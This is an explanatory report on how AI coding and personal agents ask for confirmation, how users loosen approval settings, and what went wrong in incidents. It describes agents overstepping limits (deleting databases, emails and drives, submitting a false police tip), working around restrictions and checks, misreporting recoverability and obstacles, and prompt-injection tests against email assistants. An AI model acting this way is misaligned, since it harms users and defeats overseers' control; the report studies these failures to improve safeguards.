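| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

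The policy cut Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by about 80%. Astra's overall rate was much lower to begin with, and the policy reduced it only from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the model may already have been doing much of what the policy requires.

The policy helped most with transactions and less with information. Sol's data exfiltration rate fell by only about a third, and Astra's was 0.2 percentage points higher with the policy, which may be chance. A purchase usually ends on a recognisable page with a total and a button, while disclosing data can look like ordinary work, such as attaching a file or pasting a paragraph into a message, so the model may not stop.

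An agent with a high recall score can still make unauthorised transactions. Sol asked the user about 98% of financial transactions in OpenAI's July test, yet its rate of unauthorised transactions in the workplace test was 7.4%, even with the policy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the workplace tasks contained traps and the July test may have used simpler cases. The agent could also ask and still get the transaction wrong, for instance by getting approval for one item and buying another with a similar name.

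OpenAI also tests what an agent does when it meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. The agent is meant to respect the restriction, which often means going back to the user. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the product's other safeguards. Even so, an agent that looks for workarounds won't reliably go back to the user when it is blocked.

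Astra may also behave more carefully when it suspects it is being tested. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Sol. OpenAI warns that even if the model doesn't fail in its tests, that doesn't establish that it is reliable elsewhere.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This matters for confirmations because users often have little information beyond the agent's own account when deciding whether to approve an action. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so Mowshowitz argues that unchanged alignment scores may hide a decline.

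### Personal assistants that work unattended

Operator's watch mode was designed for a user who could sit in front of the browser. OpenAI's dots, launched on September 29, 2026, are meant to work without that supervision. Each dot is a personal assistant powered by GPT-6 Astra, with its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, often delegates tasks to other agents, and contacts the user by text message, email, Slack or ChatGPT.

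An assistant like dots meets more situations in which it should ask the user, who may take hours to reply. OpenAI therefore wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave the policy higher priority among the model's instructions than it has in Codex. One rule restricts dots from engaging with agents outside their own system unless the user explicitly requests it.

OpenAI compared dots with the same model running in Codex under Codex's default policy, using the harder cases from its workplace test. Dots produced severely misaligned outcomes in 0.84% of cases, slightly less often than the model did in Codex. Both the policy and the software around the model differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference in outcomes.

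Email is a particular risk because anyone can use it to send a dot instructions. In one test, OpenAI gave each of 100 dots 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks meant to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. The attacking model had been given the dots' confirmation policy. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user.

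Human testers had more success at first. They found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in how dots asked for confirmation, so OpenAI revised the policy. The revision fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. OpenAI judged the vulnerabilities that remained at launch acceptable because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

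Permission can also change while a dot is working. OpenAI tested this in 49 episodes by introducing a change partway through a task, such as withdrawing authorisation. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. In the other four, the limits of the task were somewhat ambiguous.

In another test, dots had more trouble with a series of related tasks in which the scope of their authority often changed without the user saying so. They had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe violations but some moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document beyond what the task called for.

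These violations appeared in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve. If each task had added the same independent risk, the rate for twelve would have been about 14%. The difference could be chance, but it is also consistent with earlier permissions making it harder for the agent to track the current ones. For example, if a user approved sharing a budget with one colleague on Monday, the agent would have to recognise on Thursday that it needed to ask again about a different request.

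## How do people actually set these controls?

Many people who use coding agents loosen the controls they start with. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 began in bypass mode. Most published usage figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can measure use of their products but have an interest in the results. Anthropic released its settings data in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, to support the change. Independent researchers have partially checked the companies' figures by surveying a few hundred developers and collecting settings files from public repositories.

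### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without manual approval, in about 20% of their sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

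Anthropic counts auto-approval per session but interruptions per turn, and turns vary in length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a prompt typically set off about 5 actions when it came from a novice at the task and 12 when it came from an expert. If new users work like those novices and experienced users like those experts, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. This is only a rough check, because expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the product. Still, experienced users may interrupt more turns than new users do but interrupt less often per action.

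The rise in auto-approval may also partly reflect which users reach 750 sessions. The study covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had completed 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that some of the increase may come from people adjusting Claude Code to their taste, since it required manual approval by default.

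### Settings in June 2026

Anthropic's August post gives a more detailed picture of what users had changed by June:

| Share | What it counts |
|---:|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had manually created an allow rule for shell commands |
| 5% | Users who allowed any shell command |
| 43% | Other users with an interpreter rule, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which is nearly as broad |
| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command |
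| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode |

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had created a rule had one that barely limited the agent. If they are shares of those who had created a rule, about 24% of all active users had a rule that loose. Anthropic adds that "that share" was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't say which share it means.

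In the 62% figure, someone who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` is counted the same as someone who uses bypass mode every day. The 25% figure is a share of sessions, so it gives more weight to people who start many of them, and fewer than a quarter of users may account for it.

These numbers are from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode suspends interpreter rules, so those rules now matter mainly to people who switch to another mode.

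Some OpenAI staff set similar rules. Trębacz and colleagues report that "a sizable minority" of the company's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`, but they don't give a percentage. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent in bypass mode. OpenAI staff presumably know better than most users what such rules permit, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain why people set them.

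By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (units of text the model processes) used in the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, and its share was growing. The employees who chose it may still have been a minority, because long unattended tasks use many tokens.

### Rules in public settings files

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories and counted the permissions in them. The table shows how many files let the agent run a command with any arguments:

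| Command | What it does | Share of files |
|---|---|---:|
| `find` | Searches for files, and can run other commands on them | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Downloads or uploads data | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Uploads changes to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` | Runs Python programs | 14.5% |
| `node` | Runs JavaScript programs | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Runs shell commands and scripts | 2.6% |

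UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), overstates this result. The study counted files, and one developer may have published several. A rule that allows `rm` or `git push` is risky, but it doesn't give the agent unrestricted access to a computer.

These shares may also be too high for developers in general. UpGuard collected `settings.local.json` files, which developers normally keep out of shared repositories, and the people who published theirs may be less experienced or less careful than other users.

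Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. This probably understates how many people use deny rules, because developers and teams can keep them in other settings files. Still, allow rules are easier to create, since users can't add a deny rule from a permission prompt.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined a wider range of public configuration files for coding agents. Only 31 of 6,145 declared the agent's tools or permissions, a figure the paper calls indicative. Some of the files, such as Copilot instructions, contain written guidance for the model and wouldn't necessarily list permissions. The files' history is perhaps more informative, since 58% had no committed revisions after they were added.

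### What approval rates can show

In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its August post puts the rate at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve commands reflexively.

That is weak evidence if most requests are harmless, as they probably are. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public API and judged only 0.8% irreversible. OpenAI's reviewing model refused only about 1% of the requests it received. The samples differ, but a person who approved 97% of similar requests would refuse 3%, which is more than the model did.

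The calculation is simple. Let b be the share of prompts that deserve a refusal, c the share of those that the user catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses anyway. Then:

approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f

Suppose 1% of approval prompts are for harmful actions and should be refused, and users also refuse 2% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want a different approach. A user who catches every harmful action would approve 97.0% of prompts, only one percentage point less than a user who catches none.

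The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing. The mix of people still answering prompts probably changed, since auto mode became available during this period. Stored rules also affect the rate by removing prompts that users would have approved.

Differences between plans and permission prompts could explain much of the gap in rejection rates. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions also found that people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Users who leave the choice of commands to the agent have less reason to object to one. The 39% rejection rate does show that many users will say no when a request concerns something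 they want to decide.

### What developers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

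About 77% of the same respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 56% said they would never grant root access. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, which is reasonable if the sandbox does limit the damage it can do.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

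Developers who checked the agent's code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers review code after the agent has written it and have a list of changes to read, but to approve a command they have to predict what it will do.

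Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. An unmeasured difference between the groups, such as workload, could still explain it, so it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

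Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people may overestimate how carefully they read. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allowlists. They point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, so they don't treat it as a mistake.

### Trust or habituation

One explanation for these patterns is that people learn what the agent can do, trust it with more, and supervise it by interrupting. In the February study, auto-approval rose gradually with experience and interruptions rose too, which supports this explanation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

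The other explanation is habituation. People develop approval fatigue and look for a way to avoid the remaining prompts. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a product shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. Their interviewees' accounts fit this explanation, as do the broad rules at OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real" in response to Anthropic's August data.

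Both processes probably occur, sometimes in the same person. The reasons people give for intervening suggest that a developer may follow the direction of the work closely while paying little attention to permission prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%).

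Interruptions are therefore weak evidence that experienced users are watching for harmful actions. They are also a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and hard to undo. A user has time to stop an agent that is spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but `rm` may delete a folder before the user has read the command.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to restrict the agent's access or require approval for risky actions. This counts against the more reassuring version of the trust explanation, in which people who grant more autonomy compensate by supervising in other ways. However, the survey may have missed some forms of supervision.

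### Data that would separate the explanations

A study would need to follow the same people over time, since comparing new users with experienced ones mixes changes in behaviour with differences between people. It would also need to know which requests deserved a refusal. The two explanations then predict different results:

| Measurement | Growing trust | Habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused as a user gains experience | About the same share | A smaller share |
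| Time spent reading prompts | Falls mainly for routine requests | Falls for risky requests too |
| Scrutiny after many prompts in one session | Little change | Declines |
| Settings after the agent makes a serious mistake | The user tightens them | Little change |
| Interruptions during auto-approved sessions | More frequent, including for risky actions | Rare, or unrelated to risk |

Companies that run agent products could measure most of these. Anthropic published separate curves for auto-approval and interruptions, so readers can't tell whether the same users do both. Wu and colleagues propose two related hypotheses for future studies. The first is that people who watch the agent and interrupt it review prompts less closely, and the second is that scrutiny falls as the number of prompts in a session grows.

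*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, while the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have become less careful, but the same shift could occur if agents wrote better code or reviewers learned which problems mattered.

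Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers choose the harmful requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions individually allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts and refused the rest, so they were not approving everything by reflex. With automatic review, participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that still reached them.

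A third group wrote their own permission policies in advance and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that produced a prompt. Their policies determined which actions they saw, so the higher figure doesn't show that writing a policy makes people less careful.

Participants in an experiment may also pay more attention than developers trying to finish a task. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid participants put a dangerous request in the middle of coding work, and far fewer people caught it.

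### How people and organisations choose a level

Among developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, differences between individuals explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation could come from measurement error and from developers making different exceptions for particular activities. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to individual habit.

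Some engineers do change their settings when the stakes rise. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes several of Anthropic's customers:

- Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding, often in three or four parallel sessions. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request, Zhou switches to interactive mode and checks each review before it goes out.
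- Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, switches to accept-edits mode for sensitive work on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand.
- Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

In these examples, experienced users treat production systems and communication with other people as reasons to keep manual control. Anthropic selected the examples to promote auto mode, so they don't show how common such habits are.

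PegasusAI Studio makes this kind of choice for a whole platform. It is a website where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. In *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026), its developers describe three levels of autonomy:

- Assist: the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them.
- Approve: the agent makes changes and runs commands, but the user must confirm certain actions.
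- Autopilot: the agent acts without confirmation.

Approve is the default. The agent can read information and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because changing the shell's startup file or the agent's own configuration could alter the agent's permissions. It also has to ask every time it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. A submission starts jobs on shared computers under the user's identity, so the user is responsible for the jobs and the computing time they use.

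Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any action that needs approval to autopilot. Their rule is that "autonomy must follow evidence", so before they remove the confirmation for a type of action, they want to know that an agent can perform it reliably without human correction. To collect that evidence, the platform records what happens after each failed run, including whether the user asked the agent for help and whether a later run succeeded. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem.

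This approach bases the setting on the agent's record with a particular type of action, rather than on how often people click "yes". It is still largely untested. Most of the platform's users so far have been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software, and there was no feedback data to evaluate when the paper was written.

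## What has gone wrong when no confirmation was asked for?

AI agents have deleted databases, emptied inboxes and spent money without asking the people they were working for. Some of those people had turned off the approval prompts. Others had told the agent in writing to wait, but it went ahead. The remedy depends on what failed. The model may have overlooked a consequential step, the limit may have existed only as an instruction, a setting may have removed the prompt, or a person may have approved the action.

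### Steps the model didn't recognise

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to his account, republished by the NZ Herald, Operator needed access to grocery sites to search them, so he logged in to sites that had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 while he was away from the computer. Delivery, other fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* dates the purchase to February 2025.

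Under its confirmation policy, Operator should have asked before buying anything. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". In OpenAI's tests, the model had missed about 8% of the confirmations it should have requested. The safeguard of handing the browser to the user for payment details didn't help, because Instacart already had the card number.

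Even if Operator had asked for confirmation, Fowler might have approved a price almost $12 too low, because Operator reported the total as $19.68. It probably got that figure because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees. Fowler doesn't mention a refund.

Anthropic's internal incident log includes three similar misjudgements by coding agents. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches in a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal compute cluster, and a third attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager behaviour. It does not report the dates, the damage or which approval modes were in force.

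Anthropic also published examples adapted from the log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent wanted help debugging a script and prepared to post it on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code. When an automatic check stopped a deployment, an agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In each case the agent assumed something the user hadn't specified, and after that it had no obvious reason to ask.

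Another public case began much like the login error in Anthropic's log. On April 25, 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that an agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. According to bubbles.town, it was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the service, when its credentials didn't match. To fix the problem, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and searched for an access token that would let it.

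The agent found a token in an unrelated file. Someone had created it to manage domain names, but it could also be used to delete production volumes. When the agent used it to delete a volume, Railway's API did so without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too.

PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup and lost access to reservations and customer signups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation. Cursor's approval setting is unknown, so the lack of a confirmation prompt may have contributed, along with the model's misjudgement.

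In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about a killing, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions".

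The tip did little harm. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks after it was submitted, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A list of banned actions covers only what its author anticipated, and this one didn't rule out submitting a false tip through the form, which most people would hesitate to do.

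### Limits that existed only in the conversation

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs applications. The agent deleted the live database despite a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared and, according to SFist (2025), a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

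The freeze evidently left the agent able to change the database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the deletion to an overly broad sandbox that gave the agent write access to production resources during development work. It is unknown whether any approval setting was in force besides the written instructions.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), an article about a later incident, reports that Lemkin restored the database with a rollback. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

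An agent can also lose an instruction during a task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

Yue had used the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. In a post that Willison quotes, she explained that her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation, and her instruction was lost in the process. Her testing couldn't reveal the problem because the small inbox never filled the agent's context. Anthropic warns that instructions can be lost the same way in Claude Code's auto mode.

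Her attempts to stop the agent were also only messages in the conversation. A screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. One command carried the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

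OpenClaw's approval setting is unknown, but the agent evidently didn't need Yue's permission for each command. It's also unknown whether she got the emails back. The agent wrote in its notes about putting emails in the trash, so she may have been able to restore them.

### Restrictions the agent worked around

In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

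- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

The form category includes the false police tip and a case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Some of the other cases also involved government sites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but it withholds the organisations' names and many details, so readers can't determine most of the settings.

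Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In the URL shortener example, the restriction was part of the tool. It presumably depended on some feature of the web address, and a shortener gives the same page a different address. Rules that match the text of a command have a similar weakness.

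When an agent gets around a restriction this way, the user may never learn that the restriction existed, and so may never get to decide what to do about it. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such workarounds less likely.

### A setting that had removed the prompt

In late November 2025, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, who asked The Register to call him Tassos M., was using Google's coding-agent platform Antigravity to build a program for sorting photos. He had chosen Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. When the agent tried to clear the project's cache, its command targeted the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder.

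The deletion bypassed the Windows Recycle Bin, and Tassos couldn't recover the files, though he had copies of most of them on another drive. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

When Tassos asked the agent whether he had given it permission to delete everything on the drive, it answered that he "absolutely did not". In one sense he had, because Turbo mode let it run any command, but the task he gave it didn't involve wiping a drive. Turbo mode removed the step where someone could have checked the command against the task.

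Tassos might not have noticed the error even if he had been asked to confirm the command. He isn't a developer and knows only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Clearing a cache sounds harmless, and the only warning might have been a path that was too short. He accepted some of the blame for trusting the tool, but argued that its makers were also to blame for building a system with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands.

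### Actions that a person approved

None of these cases is known to involve someone who saw the harmful action at a prompt and clicked "yes". Such approvals may not be rare, since Claude Code users accept more than nine in ten prompts and some of those approvals are probably mistakes. People who approved a deletion themselves may be less inclined to blame the product in public, and reporters may find their stories less interesting.

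The closest documented case is Anthropic's credential-theft exercise of February 2026, in which any permission prompt would have gone to the employee a researcher had already fooled.

In several of the other cases, people had approved something broader beforehand. Fowler logged in to an account with a saved card, and Tassos turned on Turbo mode. At PocketOS, someone created a token for managing domains without realising that it could also delete data.

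### Which controls would have helped

For the six cases with the clearest accounts, the table covers two controls: a permission prompt from the harness and a limit on what the agent could reach.

| Case | Would a prompt have stopped it? | Limit on access that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: eggs | Yes, if it appeared before every purchase | No saved card on the Instacart account |
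| Cursor: PocketOS database | Only if the user saw that the volume held live data | A token that could manage only domains |
| Claude Haiku 4.5: police tip | No, since the test ran without a user | No live internet access, or a block on submitting forms |
| Replit: production database | Probably, since Lemkin wanted no changes | No write access to the production database |
| OpenClaw: emails | Yes, since Yue wanted to approve deletions | Permission to read the mailbox but not change it |
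| Antigravity: D: drive | Only if Tassos noticed the wrong path | A sandbox confined to the project's folder |

A limit on access would have worked in all six cases without anyone having to spot an error in time. Yue's case is the clearest example, because she wanted suggestions and the agent could have made them with read-only access to her mailbox.

Limiting access has drawbacks, however. Without a saved card, Fowler would have to enter the number even for purchases Fowler wanted. A limit also helps only if the user knows what access they are granting, which was the problem at PocketOS. For tasks that require deleting emails or changing a live database, a prompt or a reviewing model is still needed to separate the right changes from the wrong ones.

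Backups and rollbacks determined how much of the damage was permanent. Replit and Railway could restore the databases. Most of Tassos's files survived because he had copied them to a drive that the command didn't touch. PocketOS's most recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so they were lost too.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

These incidents show how controls fail, but not how often. The number that become public depends on three things:

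reported incidents = sessions × share that cause harm × share of harms that become public

Counting public incidents under each approval mode can't show which mode is safer, because for most products outsiders know neither the number of sessions nor the share of harms that people report. Suppose people run a million sessions and ten incidents become public. The harm rate is one in 100,000 if every harmful session becomes public, but one in 1,000 if only 1% do.

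The people in the best-known cases weren't typical users. Fowler writes a newspaper column, Yue works on AI safety at Meta, and Lemkin and Crane run businesses. All four could expect an audience when they described what had happened. Incident databases can inherit this bias. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database, is an AI-generated summary of the incident Yue had already made public.

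Less prominent users also report losses, but often without the details needed to explain them. In a post on Google's developer forum titled *CRITICAL BUG*, a user reports that Antigravity wiped their C: drive on July 21, 2026. The approval setting is unknown, so it isn't clear whether a prompt was missing, ignored or approved.

Developers have more complete records, but they can still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026 it discovered that it had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

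That search lets us calculate an incident rate, but the rate depends on which transcripts we count. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But many of those transcripts showed no sign that the model had internet access, which it needed to reach an outside system. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and four incidents among those is about one in 2.3 million.

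## How does a second model approve actions in the user's place?

A permission checker is a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in March 2026 as part of auto mode, and OpenAI added one to Codex in April under the name Auto-review. The checker in Claude Code reviews most shell commands, while the one in Codex reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

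Both companies wanted an alternative to bypass mode for long tasks. At launch, Anthropic still recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment. It warned that the checker might allow a harmful action if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the checker had too little information about the user's systems.

### How auto mode handles one action

In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches in the remote repository, picks the ones that match a pattern and requests a command to delete them. Auto mode handles this in five steps:

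1. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans the list of branches before the agent receives it, as it does with files, web pages and other tool outputs. If the text looks like prompt injection, the probe adds a warning that tells the agent to treat it with suspicion and go back to what the user asked for.
2. Claude Code decides whether the requested command needs review. Most reads and project edits don't, but this deletion does.
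3. A fast filter decides whether to flag the command. It answers with a single word, yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the command runs.
4. If the filter flags the command, the model considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. It compares the command with the block rules, then with the exceptions, then with what the user asked for.
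5. If this reasoning stage also decides to block, the command doesn't run. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.

Anthropic says auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague, the command was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent could then clean up the local branches or ask the user.

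The checker's instructions are to judge a command by what it would do, not by how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker evaluates the script. It treats several commands chained on one line as a single action.

An agent can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The checker reviews the task before a subagent starts, because once the subagent is running, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it would look authorised. The checker also reviews the subagent's whole history at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this final review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still delivers them.

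### What the checker doesn't read

At launch, Claude Code sent the checker only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's prose and the tools' outputs.

Anthropic removed the agent's prose from the checker's input so that it couldn't lead the checker to a bad decision. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the agent had created the item itself, and a checker that read this might allow the deletion even if the claim were false.

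An attacker can plant instructions in tool outputs. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's `.env` file to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The checker never reads the file containing the instruction, but it can detect that the agent is trying to send access keys to an outside address and that the user never asked for this. To succeed, an attacker would have to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and make it request an action that looks harmless to the checker, without being able to give the checker instructions directly.

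The drawback is that the checker can't verify where the agent got its information. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the checker can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. It also can't use outputs that would reveal a mistake, such as a listing that shows a database is in production.

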